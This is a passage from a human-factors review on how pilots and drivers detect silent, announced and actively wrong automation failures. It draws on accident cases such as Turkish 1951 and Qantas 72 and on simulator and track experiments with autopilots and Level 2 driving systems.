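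FlightGlobal's *Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 stalled as faulty altimeter triggered thrust cut* explains why the pilots missed the change. They had joined the approach late and had to descend from 2,000 feet to reach the correct path. Low thrust is normal in such a descent, so for a while the autothrottle's response to the faulty altimeter roughly matched what the pilots wanted. The display showed "retard flare", a mode that normally engages below 27 feet, but the aircraft's behaviour gave them no reason to look.

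Once the pilots reached the path, they needed power again, but it didn't come. Lacagnina (2010) writes in *Automation at Odds* that the crew did not heed the falling airspeed until the stick shaker activated. By holding the path, the autopilot hid the error of another automatic system, a version of Bainbridge's camouflage. Otherwise the aircraft would have sunk below the path, which the pilots might have noticed sooner.

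The stick shaker was correct this time, and the first step in the recovery was simply to push the thrust levers forward and keep them there. But the aircraft was low, a stall recovery uses up height, and most of the available time had passed before anyone began to respond.

The crew might also have escaped without noticing the fault. Airlines commonly expect crews to abandon a landing if the approach is not stabilised at 1,000 feet. This approach was not, and abandoning it would have meant adding power. As with the A330 crews who held a steady attitude, a sound habit can sometimes protect a crew that has not detected the fault.

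### A violent error at 37,000 feet

The error was obvious on Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008. One of the aircraft's three air data units began sending brief false values, or spikes, to other systems. Two minutes later, the flight control computers responded to false angle-of-attack readings by pitching the aircraft down, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011). The aircraft pitched down again later in the flight. The crew recovered both times and landed.

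The other two units were working correctly, so the computers had enough information to reject the bad one, but their filter let some of the spikes through. Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* reports that this was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours, and that Airbus redesigned the algorithm. Investigators never found what triggered the spikes.

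The crew recovered partly because the error was obvious, but also because the false commands were brief, unlike MCAS's repeated ones, and they had 37,000 feet of altitude in which to respond. Although they noticed the error at once, the pitch-downs injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers. The movement that revealed the failure also injured people not wearing seat belts, leaving practically no time to prevent those injuries.

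All five flights involved automation acting on false data, but the difficulty fell in different places.

| Flight | How noticeable was the wrong action? | What happened to the correction? |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, Denpasar to Jakarta | Obvious, with the cause obscured | Crew found the cutout switches after 12 activations |
| Lion Air 610 | Obvious, with the cause obscured | Crew never stopped the system for good |
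| Ethiopian 302 | Obvious, with the cause obscured | Crew apparently stopped the system but could not undo its effects |
| Turkish 1951 | Hidden by a normal-looking descent | Simple, but it came too late |
| Qantas 72 | Obvious and violent | Crew recovered, after the injuries |

The pilots of Turkish 1951 could easily have corrected the error if they had noticed it earlier. The pilots of Lion Air 610 felt the nose drop repeatedly for most of the flight but did not find the switches that would have stopped it. An obvious effect helps a crew notice a failure sooner, but they still have to find the cause and have a workable way to remove it.

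## Flight-simulator experiments on autopilot failures

Unlike accident reports, simulator experiments can count the failures that pilots catch as well as those they miss. The closest direct comparison of silent, announced and actively wrong failures is *Pilot Failure Detection Performance with Three Levels of Fault Warning Information* (Vreuls, Barnebey and colleagues, 1968). In this study, 18 experienced pilots, most of them from US airlines, each flew 39 landing approaches in a simulator of a four-engined Boeing jet. The windows were frosted, so only the instruments showed where the aircraft was going.

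### Dead and drifting autopilots

The researchers made the autopilot fail in either pitch, which raises and lowers the nose, or roll, which tilts the wings. In a passive failure, the autopilot stopped responding to its guidance in that axis and did nothing. Without a warning light, this was a silent failure. In a "soft-over" failure, the autopilot also stopped responding but slowly moved the controls in one direction. This is the closest match to an actively wrong failure, although the autopilot had stopped using its data rather than acting on false data.

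Pilots had to call out the failure, disconnect the affected axis and fly it by hand. If they had not noticed the failure within 30 seconds, the experimenter recorded a miss. They missed 39 of the 216 passive failures and five of the 216 soft-overs. With no warning light, they took an average of 15.68 seconds to respond to a passive failure and 7.15 seconds for a soft-over.

Vreuls and colleagues concluded that a missing autopilot action is much harder to detect than an abnormal one, probably because an abnormal action moves the aircraft. By the time pilots responded to a failure in roll, a soft-over had changed the aircraft's tilt by nearly 9 degrees on average, compared with about 3 degrees for a passive failure. After a passive failure, the aircraft flies much as before until wind or turbulence disturbs it, and the pilot then has to notice that the autopilot has not corrected the disturbance.

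The aircraft also lost more height during the slower response. Without a warning light, it descended 146 feet before pilots responded to a passive failure and 68 feet before they responded to a soft-over. All the failures began at or below 450 feet.

An even quieter failure came at 50 feet, when the autopilot should have begun the flare, the manoeuvre that slows the descent just before touchdown. On three approaches per pilot, the autopilot kept following the approach path instead, and the only cue was a light that did not come on. Pilots missed the failure 37 times out of 54, and the aircraft hit the runway at an average of 464 feet a minute, well above the 360 the researchers counted as acceptable. The crew of Flight 401 had noticed a missing light straight away, but they were waiting for that light and had time to look for it. The simulator pilots had only a few seconds and were concentrating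 on the main flight instruments.

### What a warning needs to include

The same experiment tested how much a warning helps. Pilots flew some approaches with no warning of autopilot failures, some with a master caution light that showed that something had failed but not what, and others with both the light and a panel of labelled buttons. The button for the failed axis lit up red, and pressing it disconnected that axis.

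| Warning | Passive failures missed | Mean response | Soft-overs missed | Mean response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 72 | 15.7 seconds | 2 of 72 | 7.2 seconds |
| Caution light | 16 of 72 | 14.3 seconds | 2 of 72 | 6.8 seconds |
| Caution light and labelled panel | 2 of 72 | 8.4 seconds | 1 of 72 | 7.2 seconds |

The caution light alone made little difference. Pilots missed slightly fewer passive failures, but they also gave slightly more wrong responses and false alarms, so the researchers suspected that the pilots were guessing. The light warned pilots of a problem, but they still had to work out whether the autopilot or one of the instruments had failed.

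The labelled panel helped with all three stages of the takeover by drawing attention to the failure, identifying the affected axis and placing the means of correcting it within the pilot's immediate reach. The warning system needed five seconds to sense an autopilot failure, so pilots responded to a passive failure only about three and a half seconds after the light came on.

Practice could explain some of this improvement, because everyone flew the approaches with no warning before the others. But the order of the other two conditions alternated, and response times to soft-overs hardly changed, so practice is unlikely to explain the gap between the caution light and the panel. The caution light may also have been unusually poor, because it sat among lights that came on for normal events. A better-placed one might have helped more.

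Instrument failures in the same experiment show that a weak warning can do little to help pilots notice a problem. Most of these failures made a small flag appear on the affected instrument. The exception was a faulty gyroscope, which raised no flag but made the attitude display tilt by a few degrees and then move erratically. Pilots missed this failure 13 times out of 162. They missed flagged failures 13 times on the radar altimeter and 17 times on each of the two main flight displays. Pilots complained that the flags were too small.

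### Fast rolls, slow drifts and a false horizon

Airline pilots on a low approach are unusually attentive. In *Automation in General Aviation*, Beringer and Harris (1997) instead tested instrument-rated pilots of small aircraft in a simulator set up as a single-engined Piper Malibu. They told the pilots the research was about routine autopilot use. Each pilot then flew for more than an hour, talking to air traffic control and looking out for other aircraft, while the researchers introduced four malfunctions at least 13 minutes apart.

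In the first study, with 29 pilots, response time again depended on how fast the aircraft moved. Pilots who disconnected the autopilot without trying anything else took an average of 5.9 seconds when the aircraft rolled at 6 degrees a second, 11.7 seconds when it rolled at 1 degree a second, and 17.7 seconds when the nose drifted up at 0.2 degrees a second. Three pilots never diagnosed the upward drift and flew against the autopilot without disconnecting it.

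The second study tested 24 pilots on a wider range of malfunctions. The table gives median times to the pilot's first response or, for the attitude indicator, to a first diagnosis of the general problem.

| Malfunction | What the aircraft did | Median time | Pilots who recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway roll | Rolled at 12 to 15 degrees a second | 3.1 seconds | 24 of 24 |
| Pitch drift | Nose dropped at 0.2 degrees a second | 12.5 seconds | 24 of 24 |
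| False attitude indicator | Banked slowly to the left | 34.8 seconds | 24 of 24 |
| Runaway nose-down trim | Little at first, then dived | 6.1 seconds | 11 of 24 |

The false attitude indicator fits the definition of an actively wrong failure better than anything in the 1968 experiment. It drifted until it would have shown a right bank of 25 to 30 degrees in level flight. The autopilot relied on the same instrument, so it banked the aircraft left to cancel a right bank that did not exist. This correction made the indicator look more normal.

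This result limits the lesson from the soft-overs. Wrong control is easier to notice than a silent stop when it moves the aircraft quickly enough and the pilot has a reliable way to see the movement. A slow movement hidden by a false instrument can be harder to notice than a dead autopilot. It can also go further: pilots let the aircraft reach an average maximum bank of 48 degrees with the false indicator, compared with 38 degrees in the much faster runaway roll. (Wrong advice does not move anything by itself, and laboratory experiments on decision aids point to the opposite ranking.)

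Pilots nevertheless got the wings level after about 22 seconds on average, but took 59 seconds to identify the faulty instrument. A faint horizon between the cloud layers helped them. Like the A330 crews who lost their airspeed readings, they could control the aircraft without a full diagnosis.

### Why 13 of 24 pilots lost control

Most pilots responded quickly to the runaway trim, so the last row of the table needs a different explanation. The trim motor ran continuously towards nose-down, but at first the autopilot held the nose up against it, which hid the problem. Disconnecting the autopilot was a natural response, but it did not stop the motor permanently. The pilot had to keep the disconnect button pressed until they had pulled the trim system's circuit breaker.

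Half the pilots took more than 16 seconds to pull the circuit breaker, and one took 160 seconds. Beringer and Harris froze the simulator when an aircraft was about to hit the ground or had exceeded its speed limit, which happened to 13 of the 24 pilots. On one approach, the nose was still half a degree up three seconds after the failure began, but it was almost 16 degrees down ten seconds later. The run ended about five seconds after that.

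A warning light came on for all the pilots, and a tone also sounded for half of them. Seven of the 13 who failed to recover had the tone and six did not, so the tone made no detectable difference, though the sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit. Some pilots may not have heard it, since two in the first study never noticed the same high-pitched tone, possibly because of hearing loss. Even an audible alarm would not have directed pilots to the circuit breaker. Only three pilots in the first study held the button down and then pulled the breaker.

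As with MCAS, the usual first response did not stop the nose-down trim for long. However, the test was deliberately severe. The researchers modeled their autopilot on a real one that disconnects itself when the trim runs away, but removed that protection.

Some pilots also made recovery harder by trying to overpower the autopilot. In the first study, ten of the 29 did this during the 6-degree-a-second roll, and they took an average of 26 seconds to disconnect. Overpowering the autopilot did no lasting harm in that test, but on many autopilots it is dangerous in pitch. If a pilot pushes against the autopilot for more than a few seconds, the autopilot may trim the aircraft the other way, and the force on the controls can become overwhelming. Beringer and Harris cite a China Airlines Airbus that crashed at Nagoya in 1994 after the captain tried to force the nose down while the autopilot trimmed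 it up.

Pilots had understandable reasons for waiting to disconnect. Some organisations preferred them to work with a mildly misbehaving autopilot, and owners who watched the fault for longer could describe it better to the mechanic and perhaps save money on the repair. A third group of pilots said they would fly through mild failures but disconnect for severe ones. This requires them to judge the severity correctly before they know what is wrong, which is difficult because a runaway trim looks mild at first.

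These times can also be compared with the delay assumed in the rules for small aircraft. In certification tests, pilots waited three seconds after recognising an autopilot malfunction before they began to recover. For an obvious malfunction, testers generally allowed one more second for noticing it, making four in total. Four seconds was enough for the median pilot in the runaway roll, but too short for the slower roll in the first study, even for pilots who went straight to the disconnect switch. The researchers recommended longer delays in tests of subtle failures, and training that covered how the autopilot and trim interact.

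### Are people who watch slower than people who fly?

Experiments from the 1970s gave conflicting results on whether flying by hand more often helps pilots notice autopilot failures. More manual flying would be a simple remedy if watching an autopilot dulls attention.

In *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings*, Ephrath and Curry (1977) simulated landings in poor visibility and found that workload was lowest when pilots only monitored and highest when they were actively flying. According to Gawron, the 15 professional pilots took longer to detect failures in an axis they were controlling by hand than in one the autopilot was flying, and they missed failures only in the hand-flown axes.

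Kessel and Wickens found the reverse in a series of laboratory experiments, which Gawron also reviews. People either tracked a moving target with a joystick or watched an automatic system track it, and pressed a trigger when they noticed a sudden change in how the system responded. Those tracking by hand noticed the change sooner.

Kessel and Wickens tested whether people who were controlling detected the change by feeling it through the stick. They compared a joystick that resisted movement with one that did not, expecting detection to be worse with the second, but it wasn't. When they added a second task in a later experiment, mental arithmetic interfered with people who were watching, while a second tracking task interfered with people who were controlling. They concluded that automation does not necessarily reduce the work, and may only shift it from the hands to the eyes and mind.

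In 1981 the engineer William Rouse suggested that both sets of results could be right, because controlling a system helps a person notice failures only if it provides useful cues and leaves enough attention to pick them up, and otherwise just adds work. This fits the studies well. Tracking one target is easy and the joystick gives immediate evidence of a change, whereas landing an airliner without seeing the runway takes most of a pilot's attention. But Rouse's explanation was a conjecture made after the results were known, and the experiments differed in more than workload.

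The 1968 experiment is not a fair test of Ephrath and Curry's finding, although its results appear to support it. Pilots missed 58 of 432 instrument failures while flying one axis by hand, but only two of 216 while the autopilot was flying both. Pilots were supposed to fly an axis by hand only after the autopilot had failed in that axis, so in those cases the instrument failure was the second fault of the approach. Some pilots noticed the first fault only after the second had occurred, responded to the first, and carried on to land with a warning flag in full view.

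In a multitasking experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, also summarised by Gawron, participants did a tracking task and managed fuel while looking after a set of engine gauges. They detected 70 percent of engine malfunctions when they checked the gauges themselves, but less than 40 percent when they were supposed to monitor an automated system that did the checking. Pilots did somewhat better with the automation but still caught less than 60 percent. This does not contradict Rouse, because the experiment changed who was responsible for checking the gauges, not who was flying. Automating a task may free up attention, but people will not necessarily use it to monitor the automation.

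### Gradual faults with and without an autopilot

More recently, van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues tested 20 licensed pilots at Delft University of Technology in a moving simulator of a twin-engined Piper Seneca (*Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, 2025). Each pilot met two gradual problems, once while flying by hand and once with the autopilot on. In one, the left engine lost all its power over a minute. In the other, ice built up and made the nose rise slowly. The autopilot was working properly and, as in Bainbridge's account, masked the faults by correcting for them.

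| Problem | Mean detection time, autopilot | Mean detection time, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Engine losing power | 20.4 seconds | 20.8 seconds |
| Ice building up | 77.7 seconds | 69.8 seconds |

Flying by hand made no difference to how quickly pilots noticed the engine failure. They noticed the ice about eight seconds sooner when flying by hand, but this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

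With the autopilot on, 13 of the 20 pilots discovered the engine failure from a falling reading on an engine gauge. When flying by hand, 13 noticed it because the aircraft kept starting to roll and turn. The two cues seem to have worked about equally well, and the researchers suggest that the autopilot left pilots more attention for the engine gauges.

No gauge showed the ice, but the autopilot gradually pushed the control column forward to hold the nose down. Twelve pilots noticed the column moving, and the other eight noticed nothing until the aircraft began to stall. Only two of the 13 pilots with their hands on the column noticed this late, compared with six of the other seven. Pilots with their hands on the column detected the ice 23 seconds sooner on average. They chose where to put their hands, so more vigilant pilots may have been more likely to hold the column, but the difference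 is large and easily explained, since a pilot holding the column can feel it move.

The column moved only because the simulator linked it to the autopilot's commands. Many older aircraft have the same link, but some newer ones have controls that stay still while the autopilot flies. With those controls, pilots in this experiment would have had no sign of the ice from the column and might have noticed nothing before the stall.

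Even when flying by hand, two pilots noticed the ice only when the aircraft stalled, apparently because they had been correcting for it without realising. People can hide a fault from themselves much as an autopilot can, which supports Norman's view that automation is only one cause of poor feedback.

The pilots also had trouble identifying the ice after they noticed its effects. All of them correctly diagnosed the engine failure, but only six named ice as a plausible cause of the other problem. Many suspected a runaway trim, a jammed elevator or shifted cargo. The aircraft had no trim indicator, which made these causes harder to tell apart, and few of the pilots would have known this type of cockpit well.

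### What happens when pilots expect a failure

The pilots in the 1968 experiment practised every kind of failure beforehand and then faced at least one on every approach. Vreuls and colleagues warned that these pilots were constantly looking for failures. The pilots' times are therefore closer to a best case than to those on an ordinary flight. Even so, they missed 29 percent of the passive failures that came without a warning.

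Comparing experiments gives a rough idea of how much expectation might matter. In the 1968 experiment, pilots who knew a failure was coming took about 6 seconds to respond to a soft-over in pitch. In the first study by Beringer and Harris, pilots who thought they were there to talk about routine autopilot use took almost 18 seconds to disconnect after a similarly gentle pitch drift, even excluding those who tried to overpower the autopilot. Expectation can't explain the whole difference, because the 1968 pilots were also more experienced and close to the ground, and their soft-overs grew stronger over time.

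The cover story also became less convincing, since a pilot who has met two malfunctions in an hour will probably expect a third. The Delft researchers tried to prevent this by saying the study was testing the simulator's realism and by mixing in four other flights, two of them with nothing wrong. This seems to have worked fairly well, since few pilots who met a problem for the second time said they had recognised it.

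Recent experience may help on real flights too. In the 1997 research, pilots who had experienced an autopilot failure more recently tended to respond faster to three of the four malfunctions in the first study. The correlations were moderate, between 0.38 and 0.54, and don't show that the experience caused the faster responses.

Expecting a failure probably helps pilots most when the failure is silent. A violent roll gets a pilot's attention even when it is unexpected, but pilots notice a dead autopilot mainly when they are checking for one. The real gap between the two kinds of failure may therefore be wider than the one measured in 1968. None of these experiments tested this directly, because none compared pilots who expected a failure with pilots who did not.

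Expecting a failure also removes much of the surprise. Surprise can matter most after pilots detect the failure, as it probably did on Air France Flight 447. A masked fault can add a jolt when the autopilot disconnects, as on the Comair flight. If startle slows thinking, as the experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests, it does so just as pilots need to identify the fault. Pilots who expect the autopilot to fail are much less likely to have that problem.

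## Driving experiments and crash records

Driving researchers use "silent failure" for two different events. In a dropout, the automation stops steering or controlling speed without an alert, and the car begins to coast or drift. In a missed hazard, the automation keeps driving towards something it has not detected, such as a pedestrian or a parked lorry. By the definitions used so far, a dropout is a silent failure and a missed hazard is an actively wrong one.

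A car that stops steering on a bend soon starts to leave its lane, so the driver can see the failure. But a car that has missed a hazard keeps driving as before, so even a driver who sees the hazard can't tell whether the car has detected it.

Most of the experiments concern Level 2 automation, in which the system steers and controls speed while the driver keeps watching the road and steps in when necessary.

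### The same failure with and without an alert

In *A Bayesian Regression Analysis of the Effects of Alert Presence*, Alambeigi and McDonald (2023) tested alerts directly by staging similar failures with and without them in a driving simulator. They also varied how critical the situation was. Drivers who got no alert took longer to take over, but the delay was, on average, small in practical terms. The differences were larger after takeover, when drivers without an alert manoeuvred more harshly and came closer to a collision, by margins that the researchers considered important for safety.

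The criticality of the situation mattered more than the alert did, and it also changed the alert's effect. That makes sense if the alert mainly saves a fraction of a second. A half-second delay that matters little when a driver has ten seconds to spare may force a swerve when the driver has only two. Measuring only response time would therefore understate the alert's benefit.

An alert must also leave enough time for the rest of the takeover. According to *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), a survey of research, drivers in one experiment detected only 49 percent of hazards when they had six seconds to take over, and 29 percent when they had three.

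### Steering that drops out

Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019), in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns*, studied automation that switched off without a takeover request. NDRTs are non-driving-related tasks, such as using a phone. Thirty people rode along a simulated motorway at 70 mph with their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals. The automation returned the car to full manual control twelve times for each person, and each time the steering shifted by a fifth of a degree. A dashboard symbol changed when the automation switched off, but nothing drew attention to it.

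Drivers resumed control after all 360 failures, usually within two or three seconds. In 50 of the 356 cases with usable data, however, they noticed the failure too late or steered too poorly to stay in their lane, and the centre of the car crossed into a neighbouring lane before they switched the automation back on.

Drivers responded faster on bends, in 1.52 seconds on average compared with 2.41 on straight road. A bend makes a dropout obvious because the road turns and the car doesn't. Yet 32 of the 50 lane excursions happened on bends, where the drift that reveals the failure also takes the car out of its lane sooner, and bringing it back takes more steering.

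Distraction made things worse. On one of their two drives, people also played a touchscreen game, which took about half of their gaze in the ten seconds before a failure. Thirty-five of the excursions came from that drive. Louw and colleagues conclude that the game slowed drivers' responses, but the averages they print, 1.49 seconds with the game and 2.18 without, show the opposite and were probably swapped.

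The other 15 excursions happened when drivers only had to watch the road and read words aloud from roadside signs, so distraction doesn't explain all of them.

These drivers were unusually well prepared, because the researchers had told them that the automation would fail without warning and to take over when the car changed speed or position. They also got faster with practice, from 2.21 seconds at the first failure of each type to 1.57 seconds at the third. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* mentions another experiment in which 75 percent of participants could not keep the car in its lane when the automation switched off without warning. The gap between 14 and 75 percent is a good reason not to treat either figure as the failure rate for drivers in general.

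Hand position seems to matter too. In *Do Hands-On or Hands-Off Drivers Perform Better* (Hussain, Large and Harvey, 2025), drivers with their hands on the wheel first steered after 3.7 seconds on average, compared with 8.5 seconds for those with their hands off. All the hands-on drivers acted before the car drifted across the lane boundary. Touch may have given them an extra cue, as with the pilots who felt ice through the control column, and their hands were already on the wheel.

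### Steering that goes gradually wrong

Automation can also keep steering but follow the wrong line, for example by tracking an old road marking. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, simulated this by adding a constant error to the rate at which a car turned through a bend. They call it a silent failure because the driver gets no alert, but most of their failures are better described as actively wrong. (In the most severe one, the car simply went straight on, much as it would after a dropout.)

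The 20 participants each saw 192 short drives at about 18 mph. They had to keep the car within the road edges, and they took over by pulling a paddle behind the steering wheel. The largest error would take the car off the road in 2.2 seconds, while some were too slight to do so before the drive ended.

Mole and colleagues measured how much time was left before the car would have crossed the edge when the driver took over. For drivers with no other task, the average followed a straight line:

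time left at takeover = 0.33 + 0.36 × time available at the start

All times are in seconds. Subtracting the time left from the time available gives the driver's response time:

response time = 0.64 × time available − 0.33

If a failure gives the driver four seconds, the average driver takes over after about 2.2 seconds and has 1.8 left. If it gives eight seconds, the average driver takes about 4.8 and has 3.2 left. A milder failure is safer, but drivers use up almost two-thirds of the extra time. In the flight simulators, slow drifts also took longer to notice than fast rolls. The researchers suggest that people respond once the visible error has added up to a certain amount, which takes longer when the error is small.

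In half the drives, participants also listened for particular letters in a spoken sequence. This task left their eyes free and their hands mostly free, but they still took over about a tenth of a second later than in drives without it, and then steered about 12 percent less when they had the same amount of time left. Mental load therefore slightly impaired both noticing and correcting.

Differences between one response and the next by the same driver made up 61 percent of the variation in response times that the researchers' model predicted, while differences between drivers made up 35 percent. Screening out slow drivers would therefore not remove most of the slow responses.

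Participants left the road on only nine drives, or 0.25 percent. Mole and colleagues then used their model to predict takeovers by new drivers, counting a takeover as too late if less than half a second remained. For a failure that gives drivers two seconds to respond, they predicted that 1.3 percent of takeovers would be too late without the listening task and 4.4 percent with it.

Those predictions assume that drivers are as ready as the participants, who faced a steering error on every drive. Earlier research had estimated that unexpected takeover requests slow drivers by about a second. When Mole and colleagues added that second to their predictions for two typical British roads, they predicted that the car would leave its lane in more than 75 percent of failures.

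| Car goes straight on at a bend | Time until it leaves the lane | Latest safe response | Average response in the experiment | Average with one more second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural road, 60 mph | 1.6 seconds | 1.1 seconds | 0.7 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| Motorway, 70 mph | 2.7 seconds | 2.2 seconds | 1.4 seconds | 2.4 seconds |

On both roads, the extra second moves the average driver from just inside the limit to just outside it. The 75 percent figure is a projection, because nobody in the experiment faced an unexpected failure, and the rural bend gives less time than any failure the participants saw. The researchers regard their original predictions as a best case. They also point out that a real car, unlike the simulator, would give drivers motion and sound, which might help them notice a failure sooner.

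Some steering faults never lead to a takeover, because drivers can compensate for them without deciding that the system has failed. Romano et al., in *Impact of lane keeping assist system camera misalignment on driver behavior*, studied a system whose camera pointed slightly the wrong way, as it might after a windscreen replacement. The worse the misalignment, the more often drivers reversed their steering, which suggests that they were working harder to stay in the lane.

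### Watching the hazard and still hitting it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested, with a real Volvo on a closed track, whether attentive drivers would avoid a clearly visible hazard that the automation missed. The Volvo followed another car at about 70 km/h for half an hour and drove almost faultlessly. The car ahead then swerved around an obstacle, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, when the Volvo was about three seconds away from it.

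For 76 of the drivers, the Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning. Twenty-one of them, or 28 percent, hit the obstacle while looking at it.

Training and reminders did not prevent all the crashes. Of the 76 drivers, 60 had received detailed training, in most cases a half-hour class, which explained that the car would not detect objects on the road. Sixteen of these 60 crashed. Half of the 60 were reminded to watch the road and keep their hands on the wheel, and nine of those 30 crashed. The other 30 were reminded only to watch the road, and seven of them crashed. The reminders got drivers to look ahead and hold the wheel, as intended, but some drivers still expected the car to act.

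The drivers' explanations support this. Many of those who crashed said they had trusted the car or had realised too late that they needed to act. Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 among those who avoided the obstacle. They gave these ratings afterwards, so some may have been justifying what they had done. Attention also mattered. Among the 60 trained drivers, about 38 percent of those who crashed had glanced away during the last five seconds, compared with 7 percent of the others.

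Waiting to see whether the car will brake is natural, but it leaves the driver little time to take over. A car travelling at 70 km/h towards a stationary object has to start braking about 63 metres away if it normally brakes gently, at 3 m/s². A driver braking as hard as possible, at 8 m/s², can wait until about 24 metres. Until the 63-metre point, the driver cannot tell from the car's behaviour whether it has detected the object. If it has missed the object, the driver has the next 39 metres, or two seconds, to notice that the car is not slowing, decide to take over and brake.

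This is why a driver who is watching the road can still fail to take over in time when the automation misses a hazard. The sign of failure is that the car doesn't brake, and the driver can notice this only when most of the time to react has gone. The drivers in the experiment by Louw and colleagues could at least see or feel their car begin to drift.

The crash rate on the track does not carry over directly to public roads. All the drivers worked for Volvo, two test leaders rode with them, and some thought that hitting a test object would probably not be dangerous. Nobody drove the course manually for comparison. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compared manual and automated driving in a simulator. Drivers using automation made their first relevant manoeuvre later than those driving manually, and with less time left before a collision.

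### Showing drivers what the car has detected

A car could show drivers whether it has detected a hazard. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48 drivers in a moving simulator. Each driver met six hazards that the car had missed, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle, and the car continued towards all of them without an alert.

The drivers saw one of four displays projected onto the road ahead:

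- no extra information;
- coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected;
- a green line showing the car's planned path for the next few seconds;
- both the boxes and the line.

When the car missed a hazard, the display drew no box around it or ran the green line through it. The mistake was therefore visible, but the driver still had to notice it.

Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 events analysed, or 85 percent. But the study had 48 drivers with six events each, or 288 events in total, and Wang and colleagues do not explain what happened to the other 70. The rate across all 288 could be anywhere from 65 percent, if drivers took over in none of those 70, to 89 percent, if they took over in all of them.

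The type of display had no significant main effect on whether drivers took over, but it did affect how much they trusted the car. The average trust score was about 46. Drivers who saw the planned path scored about 16 points higher than those with no display, and drivers who saw both the path and the boxes scored about 21 points higher, even though the system had just failed to detect a hazard. The boxes alone did not significantly raise trust, but they did raise drivers' ratings of their own awareness of the situation.

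Wang and colleagues argue that the displays helped indirectly, by improving drivers' awareness, which made a takeover more likely. Their statistical model is consistent with that. But drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew how it had ended, and someone who has just avoided a pedestrian will probably report having been more aware than someone who hasn't. With only 12 drivers for each display, the experiment could also easily have missed a moderate benefit.

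How well drivers could see the hazard made a clearer difference. They took over about a second earlier when it was in view from the start than when something initially hid it. At night they took over less often, and about 0.6 seconds later. The researchers describe a "night-time vigilance effect" in which darkness made drivers more aware, but in their results drivers scored lower on awareness at night.

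Every driver had also practised one such failure beforehand. As in the flight experiments, the takeover rate is therefore probably higher than it would be among drivers who have never seen their car miss anything.

### A car that resists the correction

A driver who recognises the failure has not finished taking over if the automation is still steering. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), 24 drivers overtook slower traffic in a simulator while the automation steered. On every automated drive, the car headed for a motorcyclist it had supposedly failed to detect, and the driver had to steer away.

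The experiment compared two ways of sharing the wheel. In one, the driver and the automation could both turn it at the same time, so the driver had to overcome the automation's force. In the other, the automation gave way as soon as the driver applied a small force and began to resume steering about a second after the driver relaxed.

The more the two steering forces conflicted, the less drivers felt that the car understood what they wanted. Drivers also commented that resistance from the wheel reduced their sense of control. These findings concern how control feels, and George and colleagues present them as preliminary.

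### Warnings that come half a second before the lane edge

*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested two Level 2 cars from different manufacturers on a closed site. Neither car ever issued a takeover request, so the researchers treated other warnings, such as lane-departure alerts, as equivalent to one.

On the sharper of two bends, both cars stayed in their lane at 60 km/h and left it at 120 km/h. One car warned the driver 0.42 to 0.79 seconds before it crossed the line, and the average was 0.56 seconds. The other left its lane in only one of the test conditions and warned 0.47 seconds beforehand. Drivers typically take about 2.72 seconds to respond to a takeover request, according to earlier research cited by Li and colleagues. At 120 km/h, a car covers about 90 metres in that time and about 17 metres in half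 a second.

The cars also switched off their lane-keeping functions when the warning sounded. A driver relying on the alert would learn of the problem, lose steering assistance and reach the edge of the lane at almost the same time. Such a failure counts as announced, but the driver would do little better than with a silent one.

The cars detected nothing in nine of 16 tests with stationary obstacles. Both missed an overturned car, a traffic cone and a cardboard box. In three other tests, a car detected a pedestrian and sounded a warning but did not slow down. Those warnings were accurate but came only 1.7 to 2.3 seconds before the car would have hit the target.

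Past success was also a poor guide to what a car would do. One car stopped for a stationary car with a pedestrian behind it when approaching at 60 km/h, but did not detect the same target at 100 km/h. A driver who had seen it stop at 60 km/h would reasonably expect it to stop again.

Li and colleagues conclude that drivers need at least 4.12 seconds to take over when the car must brake and 1.87 seconds when it must steer. Both figures are less reliable than the measurements they are based on. The 4.12-second figure is the sum of the typical reaction time, 2.72 seconds, and the average time left before a collision when test drivers took over from a car that had missed an obstacle, 1.40 seconds. But those drivers had been told to wait until two seconds or less remained.

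The steering figure adds the same 1.40 seconds to the 0.47 seconds of warning that one car gave, so it is weak evidence of how long a driver needs. The tests support the narrower conclusion that the lane warnings came far too late.

### Crashes on public roads

Li and colleagues based their tests on two crashes from 2022, both involving a Level 2 system that could follow a route. According to the cars' records, the drivers had little time to react.

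| | Motorway ramp, October 2022 | Roadworks, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| What the automation did | Took the ramp at 111 km/h without slowing, then stopped steering | Kept driving towards a works vehicle |
| Warning or takeover request | None | None |
| Steering assistance stopped | 2.4 seconds before impact | When the driver took over |
| Driver took over | 0.75 seconds before impact | 1.49 seconds before impact |
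| What the car hit | Guardrail | Works vehicle |

On the ramp, the driver acted about 1.65 seconds after the car stopped steering, which is faster than the typical response to a takeover request but was still too late. The automation had already failed by entering the ramp too fast. An alert when the steering stopped would have left the driver only 2.4 seconds, so a warning before the ramp would have been more useful.

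In the roadworks crash, by contrast, the street was lit, the road was straight, and the car was still 250 metres away ten seconds before impact. The driver had time to stop but took over only at the end. Li and colleagues attribute both crashes partly to drivers relying too much on the system. The records cannot show whether this driver was looking elsewhere or, like some drivers on the Volvo track, was watching and expected the car to brake.

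In 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed a pedestrian after its software dismissed her as a false detection and took no evasive action until the last second. According to Louw and colleagues, the safety driver was watching a show on a phone. The automation was actively wrong, but the driver would have missed a dropout as well.

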